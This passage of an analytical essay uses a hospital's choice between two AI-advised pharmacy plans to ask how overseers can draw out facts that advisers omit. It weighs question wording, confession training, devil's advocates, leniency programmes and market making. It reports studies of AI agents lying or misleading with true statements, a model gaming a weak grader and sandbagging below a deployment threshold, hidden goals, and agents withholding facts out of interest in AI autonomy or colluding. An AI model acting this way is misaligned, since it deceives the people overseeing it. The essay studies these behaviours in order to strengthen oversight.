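The applicant can still influence what goes on the list. The law requires only alternatives that are feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", so whoever defines the purpose can rule some alternatives out. *NEPA Basics and Interrelationship with Other Environmental Laws* quotes a 2003 appeals court decision about a coal railway, which held that the agency did not have to explore routes that would not have met the applicant's goals. Similarly, a robot with a pharmacist's sign-off would count as an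 alternative if the hospital's stated purpose were to get drugs to the wards faster, but not if it were to end manual checking of prescriptions.

The statute's wording about inaction is also lopsided, because it requires an analysis of "any negative environmental impacts" of not going ahead but does not mention the benefits. Those benefits mostly appear elsewhere in the statement, as harms the project would cause. If the hospital did nothing, it would keep the sign-off but be left with the old shelves. The director also needs somebody to describe the options in between.

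The list changed less in 2025 and 2026 than the rules on how to answer it. Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the statute in 2023. Before that, it rested on regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, in which CEQ called alternatives the "heart" of the statement and told agencies to "rigorously explore" all reasonable ones. CEQ withdrew its regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury's *CEQ Finalizes Rescission of NEPA Implementing Regulations*, CEQ concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies, whose own procedures now form the main framework. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2026), CEQ acknowledges that the statute still requires agencies to "study, develop, and describe" feasible alternatives.

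Those agency procedures may require less. In 2025 CEQ offered agencies a template that includes limits on the alternatives they consider, according to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules Analysis* (2025). In February 2026 the Interior Department rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA regulations and moved its policies into a handbook, according to the Sabin Center's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. Courts have also become less likely to reject a cursory answer. Harvard EELP reports that in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial judicial deference" when reviewing environmental impact statements. Congress may also change the statute, since Pillsbury notes renewed interest there in further NEPA reform.

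### How the wording affects what people admit

Some people lie in reply to a direct question. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two studies of negotiation, one with 80 people and the other with 74 pairs. Direct questions were particularly effective at reducing lies of omission, where someone leaves out a damaging fact, but they may have increased outright false statements. A buyer who asks about a fault is therefore more likely to hear about it, but the seller may also deny it when he would otherwise have said nothing.

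The wording of the question matters a great deal. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared general questions with questions that presumed a problem and questions that presumed none.

In Minson and colleagues' first experiment, 900 people online imagined interviewing for an internship. Each answered one question about a minor offence at work, such as taking a sick day while healthy. In the second, 101 people played a hiring manager and met a job candidate, whom the researchers had trained to ask a scripted question. The manager's firm had faced a lawsuit from junior staff and still received many complaints, and the manager earned an extra dollar if the candidate accepted the job. In the third, people sold a used iPod that had frozen twice and lost all its music, and they earned a bonus of 5 percent of the price. The buyer's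 messages actually came from a computer script. The researchers analysed 219 of these sales.

| Experiment | General question | Question presuming no problem | Question presuming a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences at work | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Complaints at the firm | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Faulty iPod | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |

The percentages are the share of people who disclosed the problem. The three questions about the iPod were "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" and "What problems does it have?" The figures for offences at work are harder to interpret because nobody knew how many participants had committed them. In the other two experiments, everyone had something to disclose.

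People mostly answered general questions with good news. Of the iPod sellers asked a general question, 93 percent mentioned at least one attractive feature, compared with 23 percent of those asked what problems the iPod had. Hiring managers asked a general question talked about free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays".

Minson and colleagues explain the pattern by what the question suggests about the person asking it. Sellers thought a buyer who asked "What problems does it have?" knew more and would press harder, so hiding the fault looked riskier. But a fourth experiment found that people thought less of someone who asked assertive questions about uncommon misconduct. The hiring managers, however, did not rate candidates lower for presuming there had been complaints.

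The premortem, a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, also presumes a problem. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain than when it was only possible. Placing the event in the past rather than the future made little difference. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did.

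More reasons are not necessarily better reasons, and lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident before. These studies also involved people with nothing to hide. A premortem is therefore most promising when nobody involved has noticed the problem. It might lead the hospital's engineer to wonder about the pharmacy floor, but an adviser that wanted the sign-off to end could give ten plausible reasons for failure and omit the pharmacy floor.

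### What an AI that does not lie can still hide

If an adviser is honest, the director can ignore the worst part of Schweitzer and Croson's finding, since her question cannot provoke a false denial. Presuming a problem may also help less, because it worked on people partly by making them afraid that the buyer would catch them lying, and an honest adviser tells the truth whether or not it expects to be caught. General questions are still a problem, because an honest adviser can answer "Tell me about your plan" truthfully and at length without mentioning the pharmacist.

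Anthropic similarly says that software for detecting lies in AI systems scores only assertions, and that a model "can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false".

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes AI agents that represented employees dividing up tasks in a simulated company. Private messages showed that Alice and Carol refused to work with their colleague Bob because he had harassed them, and that both wanted this kept confidential. But one of them had to share a task with him. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking anyone who turned down that task for "the actual obstacle".

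The researchers ran 140 agents for Alice and Carol on seven models whose weights anyone can download. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of the 135 made false claims, for example that Alice was very well prepared for the other task. Another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements, by presenting a lesser consideration as the real reason. The other 28 did neither, and most of them declined to explain.

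Two leading commercial models lied less often, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 making false claims in 4 of 20 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. But Claude Opus 5 misled with true statements in 11 of 20 cases, and this is the behaviour the hospital director should worry about. Telling five of the open-weight models never to lie on their employee's behalf made no real difference, and about 30% of agents still made false claims.

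These agents were protecting a victim's privacy, which is a better reason for evasion than winning a contract, and the experiment covers only one invented workplace. But it does show how strongly an agent's instructions can affect what it reveals when questioned. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71 percent of the open-weight agents revealed that their employee was avoiding Bob. A general instruction reduced this to 29 percent, and a strict one to 1 percent. A robot maker that told its adviser to keep the product's weaknesses confidential might make it withhold them just as consistently, so the director should ask both companies in writing what they have told their advisers to withhold.

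Specific questions did have some effect. When the chairing agent listed possible obstacles, including "a colleague", agents often took this as permission to name that category. Among the 38 disclosing agents whose reasoning Taraz and colleagues read, triggers for disclosure included a direct yes-or-no question, an approaching deadline, and a proposal to settle the matter by tossing a coin.

### Asking a model to confess

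AI developers have begun to train models to answer a standing question about where their last answer fell short. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, it receives a separate message requesting a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each, and reports anything it was unsure about. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated on the task.

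In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It got the lengths wrong but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which misled the weak model grading its work. It cheated more as training went on, but its confessions, also graded by the weak model, became more accurate until they reported nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. The total includes cases in which it behaved well, so if it misbehaved in half of them, it failed to confess about 9 percent of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a fifth, 22 percent. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to deceive. But the model had shown no deliberate omissions before the training either, so the training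 may have made its reports more thorough without making it more honest.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If the marker would accept a false account half of the time and a true one more often than that, the model does better by telling the truth. The argument is strongest for blatant cheating, which is easy to prove once the model points it out. It is weaker for a subtle omission. Suppose a marker has a 1 percent chance of noticing that an adviser left out the sign-off, and a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding an honest account and marking it wrong. A confession that didn't mention the omission would then score better.

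A confession can be true but incomplete. In a test of whether models deliberately do badly, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. After confession training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases. They warn that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for".

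In the hospital, leaving out the sign-off breaks no instruction unless the director has given one. She could tell both advisers at the start to report every serious drawback of their plans and every way to keep a human check. An omission would then break her instructions, and a confession should include it. But separating the two rewards removes only the penalty for confessing during training. The director may still reject the plan after reading the confession, so an adviser that cares about autonomy could still have a motive to leave the sign-off out.

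Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, also tested questioning on models with secret goals. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it tasks with a hidden aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more, and told it to keep the aim secret. Questioning never exposed the aim in the ordinary model. With the retrained model, it distinguished cases with and without a hidden aim almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, and recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

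Li and colleagues got the best results by starting with multiple-choice questions and then asking open ones. Skipping the first step and asking "What is your secret objective?" as an open question led to more denials and refusals. The model still pursued its hidden aims as successfully as before. Because it had read those aims in its instructions, the experiment doesn't show that questioning would uncover an inclination that a model picked up in training and can't put into words.

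Questions can also produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, admitted to four such traits in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two Qwen models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no implanted fault that confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals that the wording of the question largely determined. If 5 advisers in 100 have a certain fault and all of them admit it, but a fifth of the other 95 also admit it, only 5 of the 24 confessions are true. The director can't check an adviser's account of its own motives the way she can check a claim about her pharmacy against the plans.

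The technique is still new. A blogger, abhishuoza, reproduced the main confession results with a much smaller model and found that it stayed honest under pressure from instructions, except those explicitly designed to break its training. Its honesty also depended heavily on its ability to check its own work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from answering more fully, by putting the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter cannot change the model's ordinary behaviour.

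### Six questions for the hospital

The director could give each adviser these questions in writing, and have each answer without seeing the other's reply:

1. What would happen over the next three years, good and bad, if we left the pharmacy as it is?
2. Which checks and decisions that a person now makes would your plan end? For each one, could we keep it and still use your system?
3. What are the most serious drawbacks that your plan shares with your rival's?
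4. Who outside the pharmacy depends on it now, and what would they lose?
5. What could make your plan fail that you have not checked, and how could we check it?
6. What would I want to know that neither of you has said?

She should ask the first five questions before the debate and the last one after it. Most of the questions are worded as if there is something to report, so she should tell the advisers that "nothing" is an acceptable answer. Otherwise they may invent something.

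The second question brings out the sign-off, and the fourth should bring out the hospice that borrows drugs at weekends. The third covers drawbacks that neither adviser can use against the other. If an adviser doesn't know that the floor is too weak for the robot, the fifth question can't reveal it, but it may prompt the adviser to admit that it has never seen an engineer's report. The label paper should not come up in the answers, because nobody could call it a serious drawback.

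### Trying to get round the questions

Suppose the director had asked only, "Does your plan remove any safety checks?" The cabinet adviser could reply, "No, the software checks every prescription before a cabinet opens." That is true if the software's check counts as the same check, but it hides the sign-off. Psychologists call using true statements to mislead "paltering." *Artful Paltering* found that it was common in negotiations and that people judged it especially unethical in reply to a direct question. The second question on the checklist leaves less room for it because it asks about each check that a person makes. The director should insist on a plain yes or no before any explanation.

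An honest adviser does not set out to mislead, but it may persuade itself that a misleading answer is acceptable. In the *Trilemma* experiment, 20 agents recognised in their private reasoning that a claim was false before making it, and 18 of them argued themselves out of the doubt.

An adviser could also answer the open question with eighty items and list the sign-off sixty-first, among trivial ones. General questions drew a lot of trivia from the iPod sellers. But while any true remark answers "What can you tell me about it?", a true remark is a wrong answer to "What would I want to know?" if the director wouldn't want to know it. She could make the question stricter by allowing only three items, ranked by how likely each is to change her decision. An honest adviser that knew the sign-off mattered most would have to include it, because omitting it would mean stating something the adviser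 believed false. Researchers could test this by giving advisers a damaging fact and comparing how often they disclose it under each wording.

The open question also has to cover anything the director failed to foresee. Suppose the software in both plans updates itself overnight, so its rules for approving a prescription can change without anyone at the hospital agreeing. The second question misses this, because no person makes that decision now. An adviser that recognises the problem should mention it in reply to the open question, but both advisers may have learned to regard automatic updates as routine and so leave them out. If the director discovers the updates later, she can add a question about them for the next purchase. But if she does this after every mistake, the list may eventually reach sixty questions, and the advisers may answer them hastily.

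Even six questions can become a formality. By the third purchase, her staff may be filing the answers unread, just as an agency can describe the no-action alternative and then build what it always intended to. She could note beside each answer whether it changed her view of the plan, which would at least force her to read it. Her staff could also pick one of each adviser's six answers at random and check it properly. A supplier that gave one empty answer every time would have an 84 percent chance of being caught at least once in ten purchases. Most of the checks would be quick. For example, a phone call to the hospice would settle the question about the weekend loans.

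## Appointing or paying someone to break the silence

The director can get more out of her two current advisers by asking them direct questions. She could also appoint someone to argue for what both advisers leave out, or pay an adviser for bringing it up.

### Advocates for unpopular options

An American president depends on rival departments for advice, much as the director depends on rival suppliers. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that presidents organise this rivalry instead of suppressing it. Under what he called multiple advocacy, the president makes sure every option worth considering has an advocate, offsets differences in the advocates' resources, and fixes breakdowns in the debate before they affect his choice.

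George described nine such breakdowns, and several involve points that nobody raises. Advisers may agree too quickly on what the problem is. They may argue hard over only part of the range of options, as the hospital's advisers do. An unpopular option may have no advocate at all. Or the advisers may all think the president has to face a difficult decision, while each waits for someone else to tell him.

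George wanted a "custodian" to watch for these failures, and thought the president's national security adviser could do the job. The custodian strengthens weak advocates, opens new channels of information, arranges independent checks on a plan's assumptions, and brings in new advisers to argue for unpopular options. This is hard to do while pushing a policy of one's own. George cites a report that McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Lyndon Johnson, favoured sending troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965. If the report is right, Bundy was poorly placed to make sure Johnson considered other options.

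One of George's examples closely resembles a shared omission. In the 1960s the United States kept biological weapons that only the Army, and mainly its specialist branch, really wanted. The secretaries of defense and state could each have recommended a change, but neither would accept the political damage this would do them within the government, and nobody raised the question with the president. Richard Nixon's administration then ordered a formal study, which helped lead to his decision to renounce the weapons. The case supports George's diagnosis better than it supports appointing advocates, because the silence ended when the White House ordered the study.

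Vietnam is a harder test. Under-Secretary of State George Ball argued against escalating the war, and his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in 1968 that the government had "domesticated" its doubters in this way. Officials could listen to Ball, feel that they had given the other side a fair hearing, and carry on. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey had no such role when he tried to stop the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965. By one account that Alexander George repeats, the White House shut Humphrey out of its inner councils for months. Ball's role seems to have protected him but reduced his influence.

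In *Comment*, a response to George, Destler (1972) objected that George had carefully defined the custodian's role without explaining where the custodian would get the power to perform it. Robert Cutler, whom George had offered as a model from the Eisenhower years, seemed to Destler to have had far less influence than a custodian would need. Destler also doubted that better debate would lead to better action, since officials don't always carry out what a president decides. He quoted Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and will listen more to the person who has to carry out the decision than to a "mere 'kibitzer'".

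George's article gives a partial answer about power. It counts access to the president and his trust among the resources that help an official win arguments, and a custodian would have both, but only for as long as the president wanted to hear unpopular options. Some sources say that Johnson asked for every option on Vietnam, while others say he made it clear that he did not intend to lose, and no custodian could have done much with a president who had already decided.

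The hospital director wants to know what she is missing, but she can't appoint an advocate for the sign-off if she has never thought of it. She can still appoint one for leaving the pharmacy as it is, because that option exists whatever the two plans contain. If this advocate gains only when she rejects both plans, adding him makes full disclosure the only equilibrium in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model. He would probably begin by asking the pharmacists what they stood to lose.

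### Whether anyone listens to an assigned critic

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that people respond differently to a critic who is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of one experiment. Each participant exchanged views with three other people on how much compensation to award in a legal case, but the experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high award, either seemingly out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both versions, so any difference in how participants responded had to come from their beliefs about the speaker.

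In an early comparison of this kind, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought up more support for the view they already held instead of considering other sides. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then varied what people knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some knew it matched the assigned position, some knew it didn't, and others knew nothing about it. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, a sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed what she had been told to argue. Being assigned the position seems to have weakened her effect.

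In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. It is worth looking for a good answer to a sincere opponent because it might change her mind, but a role-player will keep arguing until the role ends.

An assigned critic may still be better than no critic. In a 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate attack an expert's recommendation than after hearing the recommendation alone. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with unopposed experts, while Nemeth compared them with sincere opponents.

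None of this research measured how often a critic revealed a fact that everyone else was hiding. The critic's sincerity should matter less in that case, at least when the fact is easy to check. If an appointed advocate tells the director that both plans end the pharmacist's sign-off, she can look at the plans. His sincerity matters more when he estimates how many dangerous prescriptions the sign-off catches that software would miss, because she has to rely on his judgement. She would do better to hear that argument from the chief pharmacist, who believes it, and to promise her that speaking against the plans will not harm her career.

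The director could also tell a third AI system to play devil's advocate. But an honest AI can argue for something it doesn't believe only if she understands that it is playing a role, and that knowledge weakened the human devil's advocates. She could avoid this problem by asking it to criticise the plans only if it finds something wrong with them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes experiments with this kind of critic. One AI model proposed an answer to a problem, another decided for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal barely changed the judge's accuracy.

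A critic's objections are more informative if it is free to agree. Suppose one pair of plans in ten hides a serious problem. If the critic must always object, the director learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and her estimate of the chance of a problem stays at 10 percent until she examines the objection itself. If a free critic objects to 80 percent of the bad pairs and 10 percent of the good ones, an objection raises her estimate to 47 percent. But a free critic can also choose not to mention the sign-off, and it may do so if it favours greater AI autonomy.

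### Turning a shared secret into a race

The rival firms in a cartel all want to hide their agreement on prices, since any firm that reveals it risks punishment along with the rest. Competition authorities can offer a leniency programme, under which only the first member to confess escapes punishment. The unequal payment for the hospital's advisers, 0.7 to the one who speaks and 0.3 to the other, works in a similar way, but leniency costs the authority only a fine that it might never have collected.

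Suppose two firms fix prices. If both keep quiet, each expects another $30 million in profit but faces a 20 percent chance of a $100 million fine, for an average gain of $10 million. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would lose the profit and pay the fine, so neither would confess. With leniency, the first firm to confess pays nothing, and the other pays $100 million whether it confesses second or stays silent. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to pay $50 million.

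| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +$10 million | −$100 million |
| Confess | $0 | −$50 million |

A firm that fully trusts its partner still does best by keeping quiet. But if q is the chance that the partner will confess, silence is the better choice only when

10(1 − q) − 100q > −50q,

which requires q to be below one sixth. Leniency therefore works largely by making the firms distrust each other. Each has to worry about what its partner will do, and about whether its partner is worrying about the same thing.

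The United States strengthened its leniency programme in August 1993, making immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation had begun. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. In 2009 the economist Nathan Miller looked for it in the timing of discoveries. If a new programme makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump at once as existing cartels come to light. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels left to find. Miller found this pattern in twenty years of federal cartel cases. He then fitted the data to a model of how cartels form and collapse, which implied that leniency had reduced the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent and raised the rate of detection by 62 percent.

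The estimates depend on the model. Fewer discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had become better at hiding, and other parts of American cartel enforcement grew harsher in the same decade. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang later showed in theory that leniency can increase the number of cartels, for example if an authority busy with confessions puts less effort into finding cartels itself. Steffen Brenner found that the European programme of 1996 brought in more information and shortened investigations, but he found no clear sign that it deterred cartels. So there is better evidence that leniency gets members of existing cartels to talk than that it prevents new ones.

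The director can't copy the programme directly, because her advisers broke no law by keeping quiet and she has no punishment to waive. She would have to write a penalty into the contract, for example by making a supplier repay part of its fee if she later discovers a serious drawback that it knew about and did not report. The first supplier to report the drawback would be exempt. The penalty would not deter suppliers who expected her never to find out. Two advisers who each decided separately to avoid a subject may also leave no evidence, whereas a cartel leaves emails and witnesses.

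### Paying for a change of mind

The rewards so far require the director to know what kind of admission she wants. *AI safety via market making* (2020), by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes a more general reward, given to an AI system for changing what a human judge will eventually think, in whichever direction. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the judge will believe after reading all the arguments. A second model, the trader, then produces an argument intended to move that forecast as far as possible. The predictor revises its forecast, and the two repeat these steps until the forecast stops moving. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives an answer, which developers use to train the predictor. After training, they discard the trader and keep the predictor.

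The name comes from a comparison with betting markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs p dollars, and a share that pays $1 if it is no costs 1 − p. Somebody who can change the probability of yes from p to q, and who buys first, makes an expected profit per dollar of

q/p − 1 if q is above p, and

(1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 if q is below p.

If a "yes" share costs 90 cents and a trader knows something that will lower the probability to 10 percent, each dollar spent on "no" shares brings an expected profit of $8. If the information would instead raise the probability to 95 percent, each dollar spent on "yes" shares brings less than 6 cents. So a price that nobody can profitably move should already reflect every argument anyone could make.

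In the hospital case, the question could be whether the director will adopt either plan. The predictor starts at 90 percent. In a simple version of the scheme, the trader earns a point for each percentage point it moves the forecast.

| The trader's argument | New forecast | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The cabinets will shorten waiting times | 95% | 5 |
| Both plans end a sign-off that the hospital could keep | 10% | 80 |
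| A regulator has banned the software (false, but the predictor believes it) | 5% | 85 |
| The same false claim, once the predictor expects someone to refute it | 90% | 0 |

If the trader cannot get away with the lie, its best move is to mention the sign-off, even though no supplier would. In the next round it gains by moving the forecast back up, perhaps to 25 percent by pointing out that two pharmacists are about to retire and the hospital has failed to replace them. If no other argument changes the forecast, the process stops. The director reads everything and rejects both plans. Training then penalises the predictor for starting at 90 percent, and over many such cases it should learn to start much lower.

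The trader must care only about the current round. A trader that planned ahead could praise the cabinets first and reveal the sign-off afterwards, earning 5 points and then 85, instead of 80 for revealing it immediately. Over a longer exchange, it could release its information in small pieces. Hubinger calls a model that considers only its current step "myopic". He thinks developers could check for this more easily than for the weaker property debate needs, that a model cares only about the current debate.

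A myopic trader would also have no interest in how much autonomy AI systems will have next year. The scheme therefore avoids the problem of shared interests by assuming that the trader is myopic, and it may fail if training does not produce such a trader. Suppose the trader values greater AI autonomy at λ, where moving the forecast by 100 points is worth 1, and the chance that autonomy grows equals the forecast. Revealing the sign-off is then worth 0.8 + 0.1λ, and praising the cabinets is worth 0.05 + 0.95λ, so the trader keeps quiet about the sign-off if λ is above about 0.88. If the trader never mentioned lost human checks, the damage would persist after training, because the predictor would have learned to forecast what people think when nobody tells them about such checks.

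As in a debate, the trader gains nothing by mentioning the sign-off if the question is only whether the director will prefer the robot or the cabinets. Hubinger extends the scheme to open questions, where the predictor forecasts the whole answer a person would give. He argues that market making then takes account of every position that might convince that person, while a debate covers only the two the debaters choose. This is market making's main advantage in dealing with shared omissions. Even the yes-or-no version could be useful, since the director could infer from a forecast of 25 percent for two plans she likes that she was missing something, though not what it was.

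One commenter on Hubinger's proposal objected that the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments herself, whereas in a debate she only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Suppose she can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of a thousand numbers. A debate can narrow the disagreement to a single sum in about ten steps, but the trader may have to take her through nearly all the additions. This weakness would not matter for the sign-off, which takes one sentence to explain, but it would matter for a claim that the software will gradually get worse at spotting drug interactions.

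### What researchers have tested

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Cameron Holmes (2024) showed that openly available language models could play both parts of the scheme, but he had not yet built the training steps and did not measure whether the method worked.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested Hubinger's method on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, using five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both predictor and trader, and was prompted to play these roles rather than trained as Hubinger proposed. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or sooner if the last three were within 20 percentage points of each other. The final forecast was more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in the other 22. Llama 70B gained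 17 points on a test of common misconceptions, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

These results show that a model can often improve its answer by arguing with itself, but some of the gain may have come from spending longer on the question. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models were acting in good faith and left deceptive traders for later work. Their tests also share the limits of the debate experiments, since every question had two fixed answers and no model had an incentive to withhold information.

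*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) offers a way to compare market making with debate. It measures how much better a model scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. The paper applies this measure to debate and some simpler methods, but not to market making. To cover omissions, the measure would also need to include the difference between a model's reward for revealing an awkward truth and its reward for talking about something else.

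### False alarms and costly defences

Paying someone for changing a buyer's mind can reward them for withholding a relevant fact. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event is 10 percent likely. One fact would raise her estimate to 40 percent, and a second would then lower it to 20. If she pays according to how much a seller's information seems to have improved her forecast, a seller who knows both facts earns twice as much by telling her only the first.

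Their remedy is to delay payment until nobody has anything to add, and then value each contribution in light of all the others. This lets a later speaker earn money by supplying the missing context. Hubinger's trader faces a similar check, because a later argument can expose a false one and the predictor learns to expect this. He would also let each new trader question a saved copy of the previous one and inspect its internal workings for signs of lying.

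The prospect of a rebuttal can deter true claims as well as false ones. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a true, useful point that is cheap to make. A misleading reply is also cheap, but exposing it would cost 100 times what the right decision is worth. The first speaker foresees this and never makes the point. In the hospital, a supplier could answer any praise of the sign-off with a flattering trial of its software, and only an expensive new study could show the trial's flaws. The director could pay for the study herself, but only if somebody had first raised the point.

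Deposits are another defence against false alarms. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as for accurate forecasts. An AI model checks each piece of evidence, and anyone who disputes its verdict has to put money at risk. The hospital director could likewise ask for a deposit with every reported problem. Suppose an adviser caught in a false alarm also lost a deposit worth 1.3 times the contract. To deter an adviser with an even chance of winning, the director would then need to catch only about 10 percent of false alarms, instead of 29 percent. For an adviser with a 10 percent chance, she would need to catch 30 percent instead of 86 percent. But a large deposit would also discourage a truthful adviser who feared that the director might misjudge its report.

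Some evidence markets have no outside event to settle them, so the evidence decides the answer. Traders might withhold evidence that hurts their bets. Hossain and colleagues limit the gain from withholding by collecting a fixed number of items and drawing the answer at random, with better-supported answers more likely to win. A setting called the temperature controls how closely the draw follows the evidence. With two possible answers, 100 items and a temperature of 1, withholding one item changes either answer's chance by at most half a percentage point. But even if all 100 items supported the same answer, the other would still win 27 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.1 practically removes that error, but withholding one item can then change the chances by up to 5 percentage points.

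This protection works because no single item counts for much, so it suits questions with many small pieces of evidence, such as which of two AI models is better at a task. But the hospital's decision depends on one fact, which a hundred true observations about robots and cabinets could easily outweigh.

### Newcomers with the same interest

Both appointment and payment need someone willing to speak. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that any fixed group of AI agents may collude, because their rewards are not zero-sum. They would therefore let new agents join as long as one expects to gain from joining, so that no agent can count on a false claim going unchallenged. But the new agents in their scheme are copies of the same model, so they would share its blind spots and any interest in AI autonomy that kept the earlier agents quiet.

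Even a critic without those faults needs a judge who checks what it says. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends finding out whether a judge responds to criticism by verifying the answer or just trusts the critic. A director who accepted her AI critic's verdict without reading the plans would gain little from appointing it.

The chief pharmacist has the opposite interest from both advisers, so she needs no bonus to defend the sign-off. She might exaggerate its value, but the two advisers will have good reason to correct her. She might also stop objecting if the winning supplier offered her a job running its new system, as some objectors to class settlements drop their appeals in exchange for payment. The director could forbid such offers until the contract ends. The director would still need someone else to speak for the hospice, because the pharmacist may be glad to stop lending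 it drugs at weekends.
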